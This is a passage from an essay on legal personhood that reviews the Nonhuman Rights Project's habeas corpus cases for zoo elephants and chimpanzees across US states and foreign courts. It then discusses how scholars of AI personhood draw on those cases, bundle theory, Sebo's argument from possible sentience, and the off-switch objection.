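The complaint about Rivera is fairer. She answered that the trial judge had listed the abilities that made Happy a person, from empathy to an understanding of causes. But a judge can't tell from a list of more than twenty abilities which ones an animal needs to count as a person. Rivera also quotes an affidavit in which Poole defines autonomy as behaviour that an animal directs through some inner process and not by reflex. That definition probably covers rats as well as elephants. Wise's practical autonomy is narrower because it requires a sense of self, but Rivera did not adopt it as a test.

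### The cases in other states

The NhRP has also lost outside New York. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court noted that courts had denied all of the NhRP's habeas petitions "for the same or very similar reasons".

| State | Animals | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Three elephants at the Commerford Zoo | Lost on appeal, 2019 | Habeas corpus was never meant for animals, which cannot bear duties |
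| California | Elephants at the Fresno zoo | Lost before 2025 | Same or similar reasons, by the Colorado court's account |
| Colorado | Five elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo | Lost in the state supreme court, 21 January 2025 | "Person" in the habeas statute means a human being |
| Michigan | Seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo | Lost on appeal, 17 October 2025; state supreme court refused to hear the case, 17 July 2026 | In the common law, animals are property and not persons |
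| Hawaii | Two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo | Lost on appeal, 28 January 2026; argued in the state supreme court, 9 November 2026 | Elephants are not "persons" who can seek the writ |

The NhRP has also gone to court in Pennsylvania for elephants at the Pittsburgh zoo.

The six justices who took part in the Colorado case based their decision on a statute. They held that it makes habeas corpus available to any "person", and that this means a human being. Their reading is incomplete, because the statutory definition they quoted also covers corporations and any "other legal entity". They were more convincing when they said that lawmakers would have made it clear if they wanted animals to be able to sue.

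The trial judge in Colorado had accepted for the sake of argument that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. But he also ruled that they would lose even if they could use the writ, because the law allows zoos to keep elephants this way. Eisen had raised the same difficulty about relying on *Somerset*.

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, a Michigan case, Ackerman (2025) relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century writer on English law. Blackstone counted humans and bodies such as corporations as persons, and animals as property. Ackerman also rejected the comparison with slavery. In his view, the evil of slavery was that the law let people treat persons as property, and the US Constitution called slaves "other Persons". This is a good answer to the claim that judges turned slaves into persons, but a weaker one to Wilson, who argued only that an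 owner's property rights did not stop a judge from granting the writ.

Ackerman supported his ruling with the social contract, quoting Hobbes on the impossibility of making a covenant with "bruit Beasts". In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), the Michigan Supreme Court's majority declined to hear the case in a single sentence, but Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented and criticized Ackerman's reasoning. She noted that it would exclude humans who are too young or too ill to agree to anything. She also doubted that Blackstone's reading of the Book of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She retold the story of Bruno, a caged laboratory chimpanzee who had learned sign language and signed "KEY OUT" when a researcher asked for his name. Welch said that the court should have taken the case, but not that the zoo's chimpanzees should go free. The Nonhuman Rights Project's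 *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) followed on 6 August.

Hawaii's elephants, Mari and Vaigai, live in a 1.5-acre enclosure. In June, McKay (2026) reported in *Hawaii's Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants' Bid for Freedom* that the state's supreme court had taken their case. The justices heard it in a school theatre in front of about 500 students. According to Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, the NhRP's lawyer asked them to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on their release. Wilson would have given Happy roughly the same thing.

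Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's high court, filed a brief supporting the elephants. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) reviews the chimpanzee cases and Happy's, then addresses why Hawaii should change its common law. Fahey had expressed doubts in 2018, and by the time of the brief he openly supported a petition. The Hawaii justices had not ruled by early December 2026.

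### City councils and foreign courts

The NhRP has had more success with lawmakers. In September 2023 the city council of Ojai, California, passed an ordinance, which the organisation had supported, recognising elephants' right to bodily liberty. It was the first law of its kind in a US city, though largely symbolic because Ojai had no captive elephants. A bill introduced in New York's city council the same year would have restricted keeping elephants there. A measure like that could have helped Happy without anyone having to decide whether she was a person.

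In Ecuador, the NhRP and Harvard's animal law programme filed an amicus brief in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey. Estrellita had lived in a woman's home for eighteen years before the authorities took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court held that wild animals can hold rights, and that Estrellita's removal from the wild and the authorities' treatment of her had violated her rights. But Ecuador's constitution expressly gives rights to nature, and Happy's lawyers had no similar provision to rely on in any American state constitution.

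DiFiore was right that no American court had applied habeas corpus to an animal, but Wilson listed foreign courts that had helped captive animals. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted the writ for Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2020 the Islamabad High Court ordered an elephant named Kaavan out of a zoo in Pakistan, and he went to Cambodia later that year.

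Later rulings weakened two of Wilson's other examples. He cites a 2017 ruling in which a chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear, but another chamber overturned it within weeks. In January 2020, more than two years before Wilson's dissent, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that habeas corpus does not protect animals. He also cites a 2014 ruling in which India's Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to animals. In 2023, after his dissent, a larger bench of that court declined to hold that animals have fundamental rights.

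The majority in Happy's case discussed only animals and companies, so applying its reasons to an AI system requires inference. A habeas petition for an AI would fail at the first step in New York because the system is not human, even if it were proved to be intelligent or conscious. The objection to transfers would probably apply too, because moving a program to another company's servers only changes who controls it, and it isn't clear what releasing it would involve. An AI might have a stronger argument than an elephant that it can bear duties, but this would not help it under the species rule. A judge could also compare an AI to a company, since humans act through both and neither can be held in custody, although somebody does control the machines an AI runs on. The fear of disruption might well be greater than it was for elephants, since a right to liberty for one copy of a program could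 put the ownership of every other copy in doubt. All these reasons concern what judges should do with habeas corpus, so a legislature could still make an AI a juristic person that can own property or bring lawsuits, as it does with companies.

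## How writers on AI personhood use the cases

Few writers on AI personhood discuss the NhRP's cases at any length. Those who cite them mostly use them as evidence of how judges respond to a being that is intelligent but not human.

### The works that cite the cases, and two that mostly look elsewhere

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes two reasons for treating something as a legal person. It may be useful, as with companies, or the thing may deserve it. He discusses the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko under the second reason. By his account, judges accepted that they were intelligent but rejected their claims on the ground that rights presuppose duties under a social contract. He takes this reluctance to show that "law's moral community remains species-bound".

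Chesterman is probably right about New York, but the 2014 ruling he cites is weak evidence. It concerned only Tommy and applied the duty-bearing test, which does not mention species. Kiko lost his first appeal because his lawyers asked for a transfer rather than release. Happy's case is better evidence, since the majority openly stated the species rule.

Chesterman opposes AI personhood for now. He writes that most legal systems could grant it, but none has to and all should hold off. He would reconsider if a machine "demonstrably experiences the world", feels obligation and can explain its actions, because he thinks the law expands to include new kinds of beings when there is "undeniable moral evidence". Happy's case, which he uses as an example, counts against this optimism. She lost even though nobody in the case disputed that elephants are intelligent, and hardly anyone doubts that they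 have experiences. If judges refuse personhood to anything that isn't human, proof that an AI is conscious would not be enough either.

In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), Sebo argues that legal personhood should extend to many insects and some future AI systems. Sebo is a philosopher at New York University who co-wrote *Chimpanzee Rights*, and he cites both the chimpanzee cases and Happy's. The majority in Happy's case feared that a ruling for one elephant would lead to claims for countless other animals, but Sebo proposes "diving down the slippery slope."

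Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) ask in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* which legal status for AI would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictory or ad hoc rules. They say most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They quote Jaffe, who wrote in the Hercules and Leo ruling that there is no "in-between" position because the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion. They conclude that current AI systems should stay objects, but a small class of future systems with human-like abilities should probably become persons.

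They also write that the law "universally" considers animals to be objects, so animals offer no precedent for a hybrid status. That claim is too strong, because the majority in Happy's case said that New York's protective laws make animals something other than mere "things", though not persons. The majority's statement does not fully refute the claim, since people in New York can still own an elephant and the court did not say that Happy had any rights. But it fits badly with Jaffe's all-or-nothing division and comes from a higher court. Sebo adds that France and the UK are among the governments that already put animals in a middle category.

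The foreign rulings are stronger evidence against the claim that courts do not recognize animal rights. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* quotes the Islamabad High Court's 2020 declaration of a "right of each animal" concerning the environment it lives in, and Ecuador's Constitutional Court has held that wild animals can have rights. It would still be accurate to say that most courts treat animals as property and that no American court has let an animal use habeas corpus.

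*The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024) never mentions the NhRP or its cases. Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, argues that personhood in the United States has never depended on cognitive ability. Women, Black people and Indigenous people lacked full rights regardless of their abilities, while companies, which have no minds, got them with little difficulty. The chimpanzee cases would have supported her argument, because Wise asked judges to treat cognition as a reason for personhood and they refused.

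The same cases would have complicated Forrest's view that nothing stops judges from holding that an AI is a person, because New York's species rule prevents them from letting an AI use habeas corpus. Forrest prefers to argue from the federal Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and a state ruling on habeas corpus does not rule out that argument. She also imagines a future hearing in which an AI's lawyers point first to companies and then to animal cruelty laws, though the comparison with companies did not help Happy.

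James Boyle, a law professor at Duke, covers more of this history in *The Line*, his 2024 book on AI and personhood. It discusses "courtroom battles on behalf of chimps" along with company rights and disputes over when life begins and ends. Boyle thinks the law may eventually give some AI systems rights, according to *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, Imagining the Digital Future's report of a speech he gave about the book.

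### Companies, rivers and idols

Writers on AI turn to companies more readily than to animals. According to Leonardo's *The Line* (2025), a review of Boyle's book, American companies acquired constitutional rights somewhat accidentally, and Boyle regards those rights as a well-established precedent for similar ones. Ehrett (2026) also writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that someone could build a case for AI personhood on the precedents for company rights, since law develops by analogy.

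Alexander and colleagues explain why this precedent differs from anything the NhRP asked for. The law can dissolve a juristic person, which they call "fictional", or reduce its rights when policy changes. A natural person's basic rights rest on what that person already is, and they are very hard to take away. A juristic person can't become a natural one by gaining more rights. But a machine could in principle be a natural person, because they use "natural" to mean the opposite of "conventional", not of "manufactured".

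They group rivers and idols with companies. When a legislature makes a river a person, the person is strictly speaking an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. They think legislatures usually do this to give Indigenous groups or environmentalists a suitable way to protect the river. Similarly, the law appoints caretakers who can sue on an idol's behalf, as in an Indian case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1925. Chesterman sees more moral content in the river laws, which he describes as using a legal fiction to protect something of intrinsic value. On either account, a river or an idol can be a legal person without proof that it has a mind.

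Wise cited a river and a Sikh scripture to show that a person need not be human. These examples show this only for juristic persons. The NhRP wanted judges to recognise Happy as a person because of her own nature, a standard no river or company has ever had to meet.

An AI system could take either route. A legislature might set up a juristic person to hold insurance money for people whom an AI agent injures, without deciding whether the agent thinks or feels anything. Chesterman warns that this could let manufacturers escape blame, because a court would order damages from a machine that owns nothing unless somebody funds it. He also thinks the comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because people make a company's decisions, whereas even an AI system's developers may be unable to explain what it did. Forrest finds the comparison incomplete because a company has no awareness of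 its own and an AI may one day have some.

These precedents do seem to persuade the public. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 online users about eleven possible rights for future AI systems and robots. The participants opposed all but a right against cruel treatment. Some then read a short text correcting a misconception, and they became more favourable to all ten rejected rights. The most effective text gave examples of nonhuman entities that already hold rights. The change was limited, though. On free speech and copyright, for example, participants moved only to a more neutral position. The study also predates today's chatbots, so the starting attitudes may have changed a good deal.

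### Bundle theory

The legal theorist Visa Kurki offers an alternative to Jaffe's all-or-nothing division. In Kurki's bundle theory, legal personhood is a cluster of separable legal positions, such as owning property, making contracts, suing, being held responsible for harm, and having one's life and liberty protected. An adult human has nearly all of them and a stone has none. In between, whether something counts as a person depends on how much of the bundle it has, and there may be no sharp answer. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, call theories of this kind "clustered", as opposed to "singularist", and think that whichever type prevails will help shape what happens to AI.

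The city of Ojai's ordinance gives elephants a right to bodily liberty. Wise would call an elephant there a legal person, because he counts anything with a right as one. On the bundle theory, her right would be just as real, but calling her a person would be misleading because she would have one important part of the bundle and lack most of the rest. Prall (2025) applies the bundle theory to Happy's case and argues that it makes a difference in court. He writes that the concept of legal personhood "has been misunderstood", and thinks both judges and legislatures can recognise certain basic rights for animals, with personhood as a further possibility.

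The idea that personhood can be granted in parts answers some of the majority's fear of disruption in Happy's case, because one right for one elephant need not bring any others with it. It also fits Judge Wilson's view that the argument over personhood was a distraction. But it does not answer DiFiore's holding that habeas corpus is for humans. A judge who accepts that holding can agree that personhood can be granted in parts and still refuse an elephant the right to habeas corpus.

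If a legislature let an AI agent make contracts, hold money and appear in court as a defendant, the agent would have much of the commercial part of legal personhood, but its owner could still sell or delete it. Happy needed liberty and had no use for contracts. Both could be "persons" in some sense without having any rights in common, so Happy's defeat has little bearing on whether an AI should have commercial powers, and granting those powers would not help elephants.

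Sebo tentatively prefers to keep the two categories of person and thing and read "person" broadly. He objects that if a middle status gives animals rights that match their interests, it is personhood under another name, and if it doesn't, they remain things. This objection works against a single halfway category but is less convincing against the bundle theory, which has no such category and treats each right separately.

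### Autonomy without feeling

Wise and Judge Rivera both based the right to liberty on autonomy. With animals it rarely matters much whether a judge looks for autonomy or sentience, because an animal that makes choices very probably feels things too. An AI agent, however, could be autonomous without being sentient.

In Happy's case, Poole defined autonomy as behaviour directed by an inner process and not by reflex. That definition easily covers an elephant, and probably a chicken too. A hen looking for somewhere to lay may inspect several places before she settles on one, which looks like a choice. The definition therefore makes it harder to argue for keeping farm animals out of court.

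An AI agent can also meet Poole's definition. If someone asks it to book a trip, it may compare flights, find that its first choice has sold out and change its plan. An inner process directs that behaviour, which is much more flexible than a reflex. The user chose the goal, but the definition concerns how a being directs its behaviour, not where its goals come from. An elephant does not choose to get hungry either. A stricter definition might exclude the agent because its user can replace its goal by typing a sentence.

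| | Directs its behaviour through an inner process (Poole) | Practical autonomy (Wise) | Sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | Yes | Probably | Strong evidence |
| Chicken | Probably | Doubtful, for lack of evidence of a sense of self | Strong evidence |
| AI agent | Arguably | Unproven, because it requires feeling | No accepted evidence |

Poole's definition does not depend on whether the agent feels anything. Asking the agent would not help much, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Boyle makes a related point in a speech reported by Imagining the Digital Future. He says people used to assume that "sentences imply sentience", and talking machines have ended that assumption. Chesterman compares treating an AI as a person because it sounds human to giving a parrot legal standing for its eloquence. The parrot is a poor example, because parrots very probably do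 feel, and Wise thought that grey parrots probably had practical autonomy.

Some writers define their terms without reference to feeling. Forrest uses "sentience" for an AI's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, together with awareness of itself and its place in the world. A system could meet this definition, or Poole's definition of autonomy, without feeling pain. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) say that the usual criteria for natural personhood are sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and that current language models do not meet them.

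Sentience seems a better basis than autonomy for the right to liberty sought for Happy. Rivera argued that losing liberty harms an autonomous being even if it is well cared for. That is plausible for an elephant, but it is hard to see how confinement would harm an agent that feels nothing. Autonomy matters more for commercial powers, because a being that makes contracts has to be able to carry them out, whether or not it feels anything.

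### Sebo's argument from possible sentience

Nobody can currently prove that an AI system is or is not sentient. Sebo thinks this uncertainty is a reason to act, an approach he also takes in his book *The Moral Circle* (2025). Drunk driving is wrong even though any one trip will probably harm nobody, because the risk is high enough to count. He argues that a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming someone deserves at least some weight, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance that a being matters morally.

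He then applies this to law by considering four views of what makes something a legal person: its species, a social contract, membership of a community, or its capacities. The last three each have a demanding version, which would exclude many humans, and a relaxed version, which would let in some nonhumans. To be generous to sceptics, he gives the species view a one-in-four chance of being right and each of the other six versions one in eight. He assumes that AI systems have no chance of qualifying under the species view or the demanding versions, and only a one-in-eight chance under each relaxed version. The total is

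3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64,

or roughly one in twenty. That is far above one in a thousand, so he concludes that if the law has only the categories of person and nonperson, it should treat many insects and future AI systems as persons with at least minimal rights.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, a sceptic would have to put an AI system's chance under the relaxed versions below about 1 in 375 to get under his threshold. Some people would do that for today's systems, but doing it for every future system takes a lot of confidence.

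The step from risk to personhood is harder to accept. A driver has to consider a pedestrian who might be there, but this shows only that a possible interest deserves weight. Lawmakers can give it weight without creating a person, as they do when they ban cruelty to animals. Sebo allows for this, saying that a middle status would also do if the law had one. His argument is also about what the law should be. A New York trial judge can't give the species rule a one-in-four chance of being right, because the state's highest court has adopted it.

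Sebo answers the objection that his proposal would overwhelm the courts by arguing that insects and AI systems might have few and weak rights, and that one judge could hear the claims of billions of chatbots together. If the legal system still could not cope, he would conclude that "the world is tragic", not that the chatbots have no claims. He accepts that granting rights to beings that feel nothing would also do harm, because it would take resources from humans and animals that do feel. With AI, this harm could grow quickly, because a company with enough computers could create a million new claimants in an afternoon, far faster than an elephant population could grow.

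### The off-switch objection

Another objection is that rights for AI would get in the way of shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark as prominent figures with this worry. They reply that American law routinely limits people's rights, provided it follows a fair procedure. Even if an AI were a natural person with a right to go on existing, the authorities could suspend it, as long as they stored a copy of the model and its current state and reviewed the decision regularly. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Alexander and Simon do not favour giving rights to current systems or building systems that would deserve them.

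Alexander and Simon's proposal resembles habeas corpus, which does not promise release. An AI might win the right to a hearing and still stay switched off, much as the Colorado trial judge expected the elephants to lose even with the writ. But a suspension that reviewers renew for ever is hardly different from deletion. Alexander and Simon also suggest that a trusted AI system could carry out the reviews, in which case the safety of the arrangement would depend on that system.

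### Laws that exclude AI and animals together

Some legislatures have tried to settle these questions in advance. Utah followed Idaho in 2024 with H.B. 249, the Utah Legal Personhood Amendments, which bars personhood for AI and animals. Chesterman says that one option for governments is a law reserving personhood for humans and their institutions, and that it would prevent "judicial drift". Alexander and colleagues cite Utah's law as a recent example of a rule that AI systems are not persons, but think many jurisdictions could reconsider the matter "without undoing anything foundational".

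The case for excluding AI from legal personhood is largely different from the case for excluding animals. A lawmaker may fear that companies will use AI persons to avoid paying for harm, but companies could not use an elephant this way. Rights for animals might threaten farming and medical research, which rights for a chatbot would not. The worry common to both is that a court that recognises one nonhuman for its own sake will find it hard to refuse the next.

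Such a ban would stop a state judge from doing for an AI what Rivera wanted to do for Happy. It would probably do less to keep AI out of commerce, because companies remain legal persons and can own and use AI systems. Forrest considers putting an AI inside a limited liability company so that the company could sue over harm to the AI. She points out that any remedy would go to the company, since the AI would be only one of its assets.
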